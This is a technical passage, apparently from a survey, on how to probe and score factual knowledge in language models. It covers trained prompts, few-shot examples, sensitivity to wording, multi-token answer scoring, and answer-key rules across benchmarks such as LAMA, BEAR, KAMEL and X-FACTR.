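OptiPrompt, the method of Zhong and colleagues, drops the requirement that the prompt consist of tokens at all. BERT-base turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers before doing anything else with it. OptiPrompt puts a few vectors next to the subject and adjusts their numbers directly, while BERT itself stays fixed. For each relation, it looks for the numbers that give the right objects the highest average log-probability. With $n$ training facts, in which subject $s_i$ has object $o_i$, that average is

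$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(o_i \mid s_i, \mathbf{v})$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the relation's trained vectors. Both methods used about 1,000 Wikidata facts per relation, none of them in LAMA. On BERT-base, AutoPrompt's prompts scored 42.2 and OptiPrompt's 48.6, against 31.1 for LAMA's templates.

BERT-base's score of 48.6% doesn't show that it knows at least that share of the facts, because the training facts can help predict the test answers even though they are about other subjects. Zhong and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer in the training facts scored 17.3 on LAMA, with no language model involved. A simple classifier that also learned which words in a subject's name go with which answers scored 24.6. It reached 59.6 for "member of", apparently by learning to answer "FIFA" when the subject's name contained "football".

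"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" tested whether prompts can pick up patterns in their training facts by training them on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network has never read any text, so any right answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. OptiPrompt still got some answers right, mostly by making the network produce the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right with a fully random network, but it got some right when only the token vectors were random.

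AutoPrompt also used this shortcut on the real BERT. The "position held" prompt above produced "bishop" for every subject in LAMA. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The lower-bound argument therefore fails, because part of the score comes from training the prompt.

To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA's questions by whether training facts alone could answer them. They called a question "easy" if the simple classifier got it right, or if a BERT with random parameters or random token vectors did after fine-tuning on the training facts. That made 10,546 questions easy and 23,493 hard. These are BERT-base's P@1 scores:

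| Prompt | All | Easy | Hard | 1-to-1 relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's template | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 | 68.0 |
| Best mined or paraphrased | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 | 59.6 |

AutoPrompt beats LAMA's templates by 26.7 points on the easy questions but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt still beats them by 8.7 points on the hard questions, so it seems to retrieve facts that ordinary wording misses. On capitals, where repeating a common answer is useless, the hand-written templates beat everything else. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that those prompts are hard to find by search.

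The division between easy and hard questions is imperfect, because a hard question may still follow a pattern that the three test models missed, and BERT may know the answer to an easy one. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot show how a model arrived at any particular answer. OptiPrompt also needs access to a model's internals, so it cannot be used on models that companies offer only through an online service.

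### Examples instead of better wording

Showing the model how to complete a vague template can also make it clear. *How to Query Language Models?* puts solved examples from the same relation before the question. Given only "Rodmarton is a ___", about an English village, BERT-large answered "farmer". When "M.S.I. Airport is a airport" came first, its top answers were "town" (17%) and "village" (15%). When "Nantmor is a village" came first, it answered "village" with a probability of 76%.

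That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the example contains the answer. The researchers picked Nantmor because BERT's vector for it is close to Rodmarton's, and similar subjects often share an object. But most of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing similar examples. On T-REx, BERT-large's P@1 rose from 32.5 to 42.1 with ten random examples and to 44.8 with ten similar ones. The weighted combination of up to 40 templates scored 43.9 and required a separate run of the model for each template.

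Examples helped most where the template was vague. Five examples raised the score by 56 points for continents and by 70 points for religion, where they showed that the answer should be a noun. They hurt where the template was already clear, lowering the score for "capital of" by 8.6 points. On Google-RE's birthplaces, dates of birth and places of death, ten similar examples lowered BERT-large's average from 10.5 to 7.0. The researchers suspect that BERT had been guessing birthplaces from the sound of people's names, and that the examples interfered with this.

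In MyriadLAMA, Llama 3 8B scored 34.3% with no examples in the prompt and 52.1% with four examples from randomly chosen relations, which mostly teach the format. The score rose to 68.7% with four examples from the same relation as the question, and to 72.7% when those examples also used the same template. Examples from the same relation clarify the question, but they also reveal which answers are common, much as training facts do for AutoPrompt. Builders who use them should therefore also report a score without examples.

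Including examples in the prompt also makes the exact wording less important. Across many random selections of prompts, Llama 2 7B's highest and lowest accuracies differed by 26 points without examples and by three points with four examples in the same template.

### Wording and newer models

The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because the studies measure different things. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) covers 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between paraphrases, but many individual answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates of up to 23% or slightly more. The invented example with the capitals shows the same pattern in a more extreme form.

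*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that its 13 models were insensitive to rephrasing. The researchers compared the distribution of right and wrong answers across phrasings and concluded that wording did not distort their measurement of knowledge. Individual answers may still have changed with the wording, because a comparison of overall success rates can miss opposite changes that cancel out.

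Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy on a set of easy science questions by about 12% to 13% for models with one to eight billion parameters. The gaps for frontier models were small but visible.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports the largest effects. It tests whether a model follows its memory or the text it is given when the two conflict. Across five phrasings, the results varied by 7 to 16 points for the old GPT-2 models and by far more for newer models. Two models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed their memory 0% and 2% of the time in a standard question-and-answer format, but 95% of the time with a phrasing labelled "of course". Because the test measures which source a model follows, it doesn't imply that recall of facts would vary as much. But the results make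 it risky to assume that wording no longer matters for larger models.

### Choosing templates and reporting the results

A builder should write several templates per relation and fix them before scoring any model. *BEAR*, for instance, uses three per relation. Five would give ten pairs for measuring consistency while keeping the work manageable. The templates should differ in sentence structure as well as wording.

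Choosing the best template by its score on the test questions inflates the result, and choosing it separately for each model makes comparisons hard to interpret. Builders who want to remove defective templates by score should use a separate set of facts. Anyone who trains prompts should also train them on a network with random parameters and report its score.

The results should include the average, lowest and highest scores across templates, both for each relation and overall. Scores for each relation are needed because the 23-point gain from changing "in" to "at" shrinks to about half a point in an average over 41 relations. For N-to-1 relations, it is also worth reporting consistency and the share of facts the model gets right with every template, since these show how much of the average depends on lucky wording.

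## How can answers of several tokens be scored?

Better wording cannot help when the answer has more tokens than the blank allows. The "uncased" version of BERT, which converts all text to lower case, has "togo" as a single token. The "cased" version, which keeps capital letters, splits "Togo" into "To" and "##go", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. A LAMA-style question has a blank for only one token, so a question whose answer is Togo works on uncased BERT but not on cased BERT.

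### What the single-token rule removes

*BEAR* reports that requiring single-token answers would exclude 27% of 194 country names for uncased BERT, 32% for cased BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, the requirement would also remove an average of 63% of the questions in each LAMA relation. It would remove 90% of the questions that ask for a capital and all of those about musical instruments.

The RoBERTa figures may be too high, since Petroni and colleagues lost only about 15% of LAMA's questions when they added RoBERTa in 2020. RoBERTa's vocabulary has different tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so a name can be one token mid-sentence and several when a script looks it up alone. Counting tokens in the finished sentence avoids this error.

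The rule would remove even more facts from a test that samples them without regard to answer length. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) is such a test, covering 23 languages. More than 75% of its facts have answers of several tokens in the vocabulary of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in many languages. In English alone, the share is 59%.

Comparing several models on their shared vocabulary makes the problem worse, because each added model can only remove questions. If RoBERTa's vocabulary contains 12% of the country names, a comparison that includes it can use at most about 23 countries, however many the other models could handle. The remaining names are mostly common ones, which are probably the easiest.

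### Filling several blanks

The most direct solution is to give a masked model more blanks. Jiang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Make copies of the sentence with one blank, two blanks and so on, up to five. In English, five tokens are enough for more than 90% of the names.
2. Fill the blanks in each copy.
3. Optionally, refine the result by blanking out one token at a time and predicting it again, now that its neighbours are in place.
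4. Score each copy and keep the answer with the highest score.

They compare three ways of filling the blanks, which they illustrate with "Barack Obama is a ___ ___ ___ by profession":

- **Independently.** The model fills all the blanks at once, so no prediction can take account of the others. The illustration ends up with "United of president".
- **From left to right.** The model fills the first blank, then uses that token when it fills the second, and so on. This gives "United State President".
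- **Most confident first.** At each step, the program keeps the single most probable token among all the open blanks. Here it places "cabinet" in the last blank, then fills the other two to give "minister of cabinet".

Refinement can also follow two orders. One predicts each token again from left to right, until a full pass changes nothing. The other repeatedly picks the least probable token and predicts it again, until the new prediction matches the old one.

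To choose the number of blanks, the program adds up the log-probabilities of the predicted tokens. If $c_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token, an answer with $m$ tokens scores

$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

In the basic version, $c_k$ is the token's probability when the model predicted it. This value is out of date once the neighbouring blanks have changed, so Jiang and colleagues also tried recomputing all the probabilities after every change. Another option was beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step instead of only the best one.

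These are the results for multilingual BERT in English, as the percentage of correct answers averaged over relations:

| Method | All facts | Single-token answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 |
| Most confident first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 |
| The same, with refinement | 13.7 | 19.4 | 7.5 |
| Refinement and recomputed probabilities | 12.0 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
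| Refinement, recomputed probabilities and beam search | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

The most elaborate method nearly doubled accuracy on longer answers, from 5.57% to 11.06%. For example, the model completed "The capital of India is" with "Rajasthan" under independent filling and with "New Delhi" under the best method. But accuracy on single-token answers fell by more than half, and the overall score also fell. A better search finds longer phrases that score higher than the correct short answer. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in", "his own words" scored higher than the one-token answer, "Spanish".

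Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing how many blanks the answer needs. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the correct number, accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages, so an accuracy of 10% would become 17.5%. A benchmark should not normally supply the number, because it is a hint. Given three blanks, a model no longer has to consider any one-token or two-token capital.

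Even with the right number of blanks, many answers were poor. In a sample of English predictions, 22% repeated all or part of the subject, and 18% were uninformative, as in "Switzerland is named after him". Jiang and colleagues suggest that restricting answers to suitable kinds of entities could prevent some of these errors.

*X-FACTR* also shows how much the single-token rule inflated BERT's scores. With independent filling, the ordinary English BERT scored 31.2% on *X-FACTR*'s single-token answers, 5.9% on longer answers and 17.9% overall. The single-token score is almost the same as BERT-base's 31.1% on LAMA's T-REx questions.

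A masked model can also write an answer of any length from left to right. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) did this with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, by repeatedly adding a blank to the end of the text and filling it. With only one blank before the end marker, the model tends to end the sentence, for example with a full stop, so he kept two spare blanks after the one being filled. DeBERTa did well on several kinds of task, but did much worse than GPT-3 at answering questions from memory.

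### Scoring a complete sentence

A builder who already has a list of possible answers can avoid guessing the answer's length. The program puts each answer into the template and selects the complete sentence to which the model assigns the highest probability. "Kampala" and "Bandar Seri Begawan" can then be compared even though one is much longer.

For a causal model, the log-probability of a sentence $W$ with tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

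$$\log P(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A masked model has no such formula, because it predicts each token from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. They make one copy of the sentence for each token, blank out that token, and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the missing tokens. With $W_{\setminus t}$ for the sentence without its $t$-th token, this is

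$$\text{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

The result is not the log-probability of the sentence, as their example of "San Francisco" shows:

| Model | "San" | "Francisco" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (causal) | −7.749 | −0.944 | −8.693 |
| RoBERTa (masked) | −0.006 | −1.000 | −1.006 |

GPT-2 has to predict "San" with no context, which is hard, while RoBERTa is given "Francisco", which makes "San" nearly certain. Read as probabilities, the totals would be about 1 in 6,000 for GPT-2 and 37% for RoBERTa. The scores are useful only for ranking sentences within one model, so this gap doesn't mean that RoBERTa assigns the name a far higher probability.

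### Words in several pieces

The same effect inflates scores when a model's vocabulary splits a word. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir". Given the last two pieces, the first is easy to predict, even in a sentence where nobody would expect a souvenir. In an extreme case from Samuel, DeBERTa splits "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" into nine pieces and gives it a pseudo-log-likelihood of −2.1, compared with −9.6 for the common word "super".

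Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, correct this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. Here is what the model sees in each version when it scores "The traveler lost the souvenir":

| Piece to predict | Original method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| so | The traveler lost the ___ ##uven ##ir | The traveler lost the ___ ___ ___ |
| ##uven | The traveler lost the so ___ ##ir | The traveler lost the so ___ ___ |
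| ##ir | The traveler lost the so ##uven ___ | The traveler lost the so ##uven ___ |

They also tried hiding all the other pieces of the word, but this penalized split words too heavily. Hiding everything to the right, as for a causal model, worked badly for BERT because it had not been trained on such input.

Kauf and Ivanova tested the formulas on 782 pairs of short sentences. Longer sentences should generally be less probable, but BERT's scores under the original method tended to rise with the number of tokens. The correction reversed this trend. It also made the scores follow word frequency more closely and agree much better with GPT-2's.

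The effect on benchmark scores is smaller. On BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, the correction added 0.2 to 1.3 points for the four models tested. *BEAR* uses the corrected method but found no significant difference from the original when it summed the token scores.

The correction stops at the end of a word, so names of several words keep some of their advantage. When the model predicts "Buenos", "Aires" is still visible, just as "Francisco" was to RoBERTa. Samuel's alternative hides the next two tokens, whether or not they belong to the same word, which should reduce this problem for short names.

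### Ranking the answers in BEAR

*BEAR* applies this scoring to facts. Its example uses the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]." with four possible answers for Uganda:

| Sentence | Log-likelihood | Share among the four |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 65% |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 26% |
| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 7% |
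| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 2% |

Kampala has the highest score, so the model gets the question right. The shares come from applying softmax to the four scores, which ignores every answer outside the list. Kampala's 65% is therefore not the probability that the model would answer "Kampala" if it completed the sentence freely. Adding more capitals to the list would lower all four shares.

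*BEAR* adds up the token scores instead of averaging them, because averaging tended to give lower accuracy. Suppose the Kampala sentence has 8 tokens and the Bandar Seri Begawan sentence has 12 (invented numbers). Their averages are −0.78 and −0.59, so the wrong answer now scores higher. Given "Bandar Seri", the rest of the name is easy to predict, and those easy tokens raise the average without making the answer any more likely to be correct.

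Jiang and colleagues found a similar result. Dividing an answer's score by its number of tokens lowered the accuracy of multilingual BERT in English from 13.7% to 8.6%. Averaging is still common. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, reports averages to reduce the effect of option length. This concern is reasonable because a sum usually penalizes a long answer for its extra tokens, but the evidence favours the sum for names.

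For masked models, accuracy dropped significantly when *BEAR* scored only the answer instead of the whole sentence, although this would save a lot of computing because the rest of the sentence is the same for every option. The drop is probably because the other tokens contain evidence too. The model should find "Uganda" easy to predict in "The capital of ___ is Kampala" but improbable in "The capital of ___ is London". Scoring the whole sentence therefore checks the connection in both directions and makes it harder for a famous city to be chosen merely because it is famous.

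If the template ends with the answer, scoring the whole sentence with a causal model ranks the options the same way as scoring only the answer. The tokens before the answer are identical in every option, so they add the same amount to each score.

Ranking can be slow. With 60 capitals to choose from, a causal model has to process 60 sentences per question. A masked model needs a separate copy of each sentence for every token, so sentences of eight tokens would require 480 copies. BERT-base took about four times as long as a GPT-2 model of similar size, finishing the standard version of *BEAR* in around 16 minutes on a good consumer graphics card and the larger version in almost 4.5 hours. *LM-Pub-Quiz* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2024) provides the scoring code as a Python package, which can also run during training to show which facts a model gains or loses.

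### Letting the model write its answer

Causal models can continue the sentence or answer a question, and a script can compare the result with the correct name. This method needs no list of options and works for models available only as an online service. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* ranks options by likelihood for open models but uses generated text for closed ones because their token probabilities were unavailable.

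Answers of several tokens are hard to compare with a reference answer because the same entity can have several names. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) gives the example of a Paris Métro station that belongs to RATP. "RATP Group" and "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)" name the same owner, but a script that requires an exact match rejects one of them. Accepting similar strings does not solve this, because the wrong answer "Paris" is more similar to the long name than "RATP Group" is.

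Their solution is to make the model answer with a name from a fixed list:

1. For each question, collect every object that the knowledge base has for the relation, with one official name for each.
2. Store the names as a tree of tokens, so that names with the same beginning share a branch.
3. Show the model a few solved examples and the question.
4. At each step, allow only tokens that continue a name in the tree. After a complete name, the model may stop or add another.

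If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

$$P'(w) = \frac{P(w)}{\sum_{a \in A} P(a)} \quad \text{for } w \in A$$

Rescaling changes the model's probabilities. If "Bandar Seri Begawan" is the only candidate name that starts with "Bandar", the next token gets a probability of 1, however low its original probability was. For this reason, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) calculates its confidence scores in a separate pass without the restriction.

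Choosing one token at a time can also miss the most probable name. Suppose, for the capital of Seychelles, a model gives "Victoria" a probability of 0.3 and "Port" 0.4, divided equally among Port Louis, Port Moresby, Port Vila and Port of Spain. A program that always takes the most probable token will choose "Port" and finish with a name whose total probability is only 0.1. Ranking complete sentences would correctly choose Victoria. Beam search makes this error less likely.

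El Hamdani and colleagues tested 11 open models with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. They used 19,137 questions of their own, made from the knowledge base YAGO, and 12,200 from KAMEL, a benchmark of Wikidata facts. Since a question can have several answers, they report F1 scores, some of which were:

| Model | YAGO, free | YAGO, restricted | KAMEL, free | KAMEL, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
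| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 46.0 | 8.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 17.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.9 | 24.3 | 5.7 | 11.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.5 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 17.5 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

Every model improved on both sets. Llama 3.1 8B with restricted answers scored slightly higher on the YAGO questions than the 70B model with unrestricted answers. El Hamdani and colleagues conclude that ordinary evaluation underestimates models' knowledge.

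That is partly true, but the restriction does two things at once. It makes the model use the expected name, and it tells the model which answers are possible for the relation. To separate these effects, El Hamdani and colleagues replaced the short lists with a single tree of about 3.6 million names. These are the F1 scores on the YAGO questions:

| Model | Free | Any of 3.6 million names | Only objects of the relation |
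|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.3 | 35.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 29.1 | 33.0 |

For the 70B model, requiring a valid name accounts for only 3.5 of the 13.7 points gained. The other 10.2 come from narrowing the list, which makes the question easier. For the 8B model, requiring a valid name accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Short lists can help a great deal in some relations. On KAMEL's questions about singers' voice types, which have few possible answers, the 70B model rose from 0% to 45.3%.

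Restricted generation requires control over each step of generation, which online services may not offer. El Hamdani and colleagues therefore also tried putting the list of names in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.5 this way, close to its 33.0 with restricted generation, but SmolLM2 1.7B dropped to 4.3, below its 8.0 with no list at all. The comparison may be unreliable, because it covers only relations with short lists, yet most of the scores reported for the other two methods are identical to those for the full set of questions.

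### Choosing a method

| Method | Work per question | Access needed | Effect of length | What a right answer means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling several blanks | About 5 to 50 passes for up to five blanks, more with beam search | A masked model's token probabilities | The program has to guess the number of blanks | The model produced the name without a list |
| Ranking sentences | One pass per option, or one per token of each option for masked models | Token probabilities | A sum favours short names and an average favours long ones | The model preferred the true sentence to the listed alternatives |
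| Free generation | One step per token written | Only the text | Extra words or a short form can fail the match | The model produced a name that the script recognized |
| Restricted generation | One step per token, plus building the tree | Control over each step | Names with a common beginning can gain an advantage | The model reached the right name among those allowed |

When there are many options, generation usually requires the least computation. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) points out that ranking requires one pass per candidate, while generation requires one step per token. However, a computer can process many candidates at once, whereas each generation step has to wait for the previous one.

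Ranking whole sentences by their summed scores is probably the best choice for open models and relations with a manageable list of answers. It applies the same rule to long and short names and works for both masked and causal models. For closed models, free generation is often the only practical option.

Scores from different methods are not comparable, even for the same model and facts. Suppose a model has learned 30% of the capitals in a test. If it has to produce the names without a list, it will score about 30%. If it chooses among 20 capitals and guesses at random on the rest, it will score 33.5%. If it can also rule out the capitals outside Africa, and only five of the 20 are African, it will score 44% on questions about African countries. Subtracting the random-guessing score, which is 4.7% on *BEAR*, would not correct for this elimination.

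The choice of method can also change how much larger models appear to improve. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models on 88,910 multiple-choice questions in two ways. They turned each option into a statement and checked whether the model gave the true one the highest likelihood, and they also showed the model the question with its options and asked for an answer. Small models often did better with likelihood ranking, but accuracy with prompting rose much faster with size, and the largest models did far better when prompted.

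Bondielli and colleagues ranked options by the average score per token, which *BEAR* found to be worse than the sum, so some of the gap may come from that choice. Including all the options in the prompt also seems to matter. When they did this in a smaller experiment, still scoring each option by likelihood, accuracy rose with model size much as it did for prompted answers.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a large gap between likelihood scoring and generated answers, even on the same multiple-choice questions, with generation scoring higher on every benchmark tested. Models also did worse when they could not write out their reasoning first. That probably matters less for naming capitals than for mathematics, but anyone publishing a score should always state the scoring method, the number of options and whether the model could reason before answering.

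## Which answers count as correct?

An answer key can omit correct answers under any scoring method, as it did for Kenya's diplomatic relations. *BEAR* gives the example "Germany shares a border with ___". If the question comes from the triple (Germany, shares border with, Poland), the key contains only Poland. A model that answers "Denmark" then gets no credit, although Germany also borders Denmark and seven other countries.

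### Several correct objects

Suppose a model's ranking for this question starts with Denmark, Poland, Hungary and Austria (an invented example), with the other neighbours further down. Germany has nine neighbours, so the benchmark may include the same question nine times, each time with a different neighbour as the key. Under plain P@1, the model is right only when the key is Denmark, so it scores 11% on these nine items. Even a model that ranked all nine neighbours above every other answer would score 11%, because only one answer can be ranked first.

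One remedy is to remove the other valid objects before ranking, as LAMA does. Petroni and colleagues took this rule from earlier research on completing knowledge bases. When the key is Poland, the script deletes Denmark, Austria and the other neighbours from the ranking, which moves Poland up to first place. Denmark also passes when it is the key. The other seven neighbours still fail because Hungary ranks above them, so the score is 22%. A model that ranked all nine neighbours above every other country would score 100% under this rule.

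This rule only works if the benchmark's data include the other objects. Kalo and Fichtel (2022), in *KAMEL*, counted 31,479 questions in LAMA and found more than one answer for only 1,035 (about 3%). That is probably why *BEAR* can fairly criticise LAMA for marking correct answers wrong even though LAMA has the rule.

A more lenient rule accepts any valid object. The model's first guess, Denmark, is a neighbour of Germany, so the model scores 100% on Germany, but a model that knew of no other neighbour would get the same score. Random guesses are also more likely to be right. *DLAMA* accepts both Africa and Asia for "Egypt is located in ___" and has the model rank five options, so a random guess is right 40% of the time.

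To use this rule, the builder needs every valid object, including those that the original query excluded. *DLAMA* therefore runs a second query for each subject. If the first query selected only citizens of Arab countries, the second also retrieves their other citizenships.

The third remedy is to ask for the whole list and measure two things. Precision $P$ is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of the correct answers that the model gives. The F1 score combines them:

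$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If the model lists its top four countries, three are right, so precision is 75%. It has found three of the nine neighbours, so recall is 33% and F1 is 46%.

Finally, the builder can drop such relations, as *BEAR* does. This avoids the problem but also loses facts about borders, occupations and spoken languages. *FAME* (2024), a benchmark for methods that edit the facts in a model, drops only the facts whose subject has several objects. That keeps more of the data, but it fails to catch any subject that has two objects in reality and only one in the knowledge base.

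The same ranking therefore gets very different scores:

| Rule | What the script counts | Score for Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the key | 1 of 9 questions right | 11% |
| Remove other valid objects first | 2 of 9 questions right | 22% |
| Accept any valid object | The first guess is a neighbour | 100% |
| Ask for the whole list | 3 of 4 answers right, 3 of 9 neighbours found | 46% (F1) |
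| Drop the relation | Nothing | None |

Removing the other valid objects is a sensible default for a ranking, since it tests each fact separately. Accepting any valid object is easier to explain, but a builder who does this should report separate results for questions with one answer and questions with several.

### KAMEL asks for the whole list

Kalo and Fichtel wanted to test facts that a model could have seen in training. They used software to match Wikidata triples with the full text of English Wikipedia, which gave 9.9 million triples. They removed those whose subject gives away the object, such as (Kenya national rugby league team, sport, rugby league). They also removed relations such as length, whose answers need a unit, and relations whose answers make little sense without qualifiers.

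The resulting test has 234 relations with 200 questions each. About 9% of the questions have several answers, up to ten. Some answers are numbers, such as how many seasons a television series has, and for dates, only the year counts.

KAMEL uses ordinary questions instead of cloze sentences. Each question follows one, five or ten solved examples from the same relation, which show the model how to separate its answers with semicolons and mark the end of the list. For the languages that Natalie Portman speaks, the answer key lists English, Spanish, Hebrew, Japanese and French. If a model answers English, Spanish, French and Italian, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%.

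These are the F1 scores in percent, averaged over relations:

| Model | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 7.1 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| OPT 1.3B | 7.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.1 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-J 6B | 10.2 | 16.0 | 17.3 |
| OPT 13B | 10.9 | 16.3 | 17.6 |

A baseline that always gives a relation's most common answer from the training set scores 9.7. The best of these models, all from 2022 or earlier, scores only about eight points higher. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, OPT 13B scored 24.0 on KAMEL and 52.9 on LAMA. KAMEL's answers can be long and rare, and many of its subjects are obscure, which probably explains most of the gap.

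Kalo and Fichtel asked for lists because some questions have several answers, but the models did badly on those questions. F1 was a little above 5% for questions with two answers and between 1% and 5% for longer lists. Kalo and Fichtel partly blame their own prompts. They chose the solved examples at random, and most had a single answer, so the prompts gave no indication that a question might need more. The scores may therefore understate the models' knowledge.

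Scores for individual relations ranged from 0% to 93%. "Animal breed" scored highest, but most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is nearly always "Thoroughbred". "Shares border with" scored 0%, mainly because most of its questions are about small municipalities.

Dates of birth also scored 0%. OPT 13B always produced a plausible year, but it was off by 59 years on average. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is one year off, so the average error is also worth reporting for numbers.

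### Where to cut a ranked list

A masked model ranks possible answers, so someone has to decide how many of the top ones to accept. Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, compared five ways of doing this. They took seven relations with about 200 subjects each, collected BERT-large's 500 most probable tokens for each subject, and removed words of the wrong type, which left about 120 candidates per subject. They set the cut-offs using a separate group of subjects.

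| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed number of objects | 54.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 |
| Keep objects above a minimum probability | 57.9 | 59.2 | 47.4 |
| Keep the top objects until their probabilities add up to a limit | 43.8 | 51.1 | 34.4 |
| Ask the model how many objects there are | 27.7 | 59.5 | 35.1 |
| Ask the model whether each object is right | 9.1 | 45.3 | 8.0 |

(The average F1 can be lower than both averages beside it because the researchers computed it for each subject first.)

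The fixed number did best overall, but it is a crude rule for borders. If the number is three, the model can find at most a third of Germany's neighbours, and at least two of its three answers for Portugal must be wrong, because Portugal borders only Spain.

Asking BERT how many correct objects a subject has, or whether a given object is correct, didn't help. For prompts like "Italy borders a total of ___ countries", it almost always gave a number above ten, which was too high for most subjects. When the researchers asked about each object separately and accepted those for which "yes" was more probable than "no", they accepted almost all of them.

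Even a perfect cutoff would not have fixed most of the errors. Singhania and colleagues used the answer key to choose the best cutoff for each subject and got an F1 of 61.3, only about 12 points above the best practical rule. About 28% of the valid objects were not among the candidates, probably in part because their names didn't fit in one token. Another 27% ranked below the best cutoff.

### Names and level of detail

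A right answer can also be marked wrong because it uses a different name from the one in the answer key, as "RATP Group" did. WikiFact, the part of Stanford University's HELM benchmark collection that uses Wikidata, accepts any alias of any valid object. KAMEL also accepts aliases, which raised OPT 13B's score from 16.1 to 17.6.

Accepting aliases can also give credit to wrong answers. If Wikidata lists "Congo" as an alias for both the Republic of the Congo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a model that answers "Congo" can get credit whichever country is correct. A script can find aliases that several objects of a relation share and remove them from the answer key.

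Aliases miss many differences in word form. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", Petroni and colleagues' key has "dog", but BERT-large answered "dogs". For the office held by Clement VII, it ranked "Pope" above "pope", and only "pope" matched the key. Ignoring capitalization and plural endings fixes these cases. *DLAMA* went further in its analysis of religion and treated "Christian" and "Christianity" as the same answer.

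Answers that are true but broader or narrower than the key are harder to score. Wikidata gave Australia's official language as English but the United States' as American English, so a model that answered "English" for both would be marked wrong for the United States. *DLAMA* can also accept broader classes of the correct object, as long as they occur as objects of the same relation. It doesn't extend this to narrower answers, so "American English" would still be wrong for Australia.

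The rule also wouldn't work for places, because Paris is part of France, not a kind of France. A builder could follow Wikidata's links from cities to regions and countries instead, but "Europe" would then count as a correct answer for where someone was born. It is usually better to name the level of detail in the template, as when it asks for a work's country of origin, and accept only answers at that level.

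### Correct answers that Wikidata lacks

All these rules depend on Wikidata's list of objects, which is often incomplete. Wikidata isn't meant to list every language a person speaks, so a missing language is unknown rather than false, but benchmarks count it as false. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh make the same criticism of the usual ranking scores for knowledge bases, which compare each known fact with all the unknown ones as if those were false.

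An incomplete answer key can lower a score substantially. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are true, but the key contains only 80% of the true objects. If the model is as likely to give a missing object as a listed one, it will score 72%. A better model has the same problem, because its additional correct answers may also be missing from the key. *BEAR* excludes the relation "made from material" because Wikidata often lists only an item's main materials.

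Researchers have measured other faults in the answer key more often than missing objects. *FAME* reports that 96 of 100 triples from Wikidata and a similar database, DBpedia, agreed with outside sources. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they know, describes a check of 557 questions about obscure Wikidata facts. The researchers corrected four answers, reworded 64 questions and replaced 51, changing about 21% of the set.

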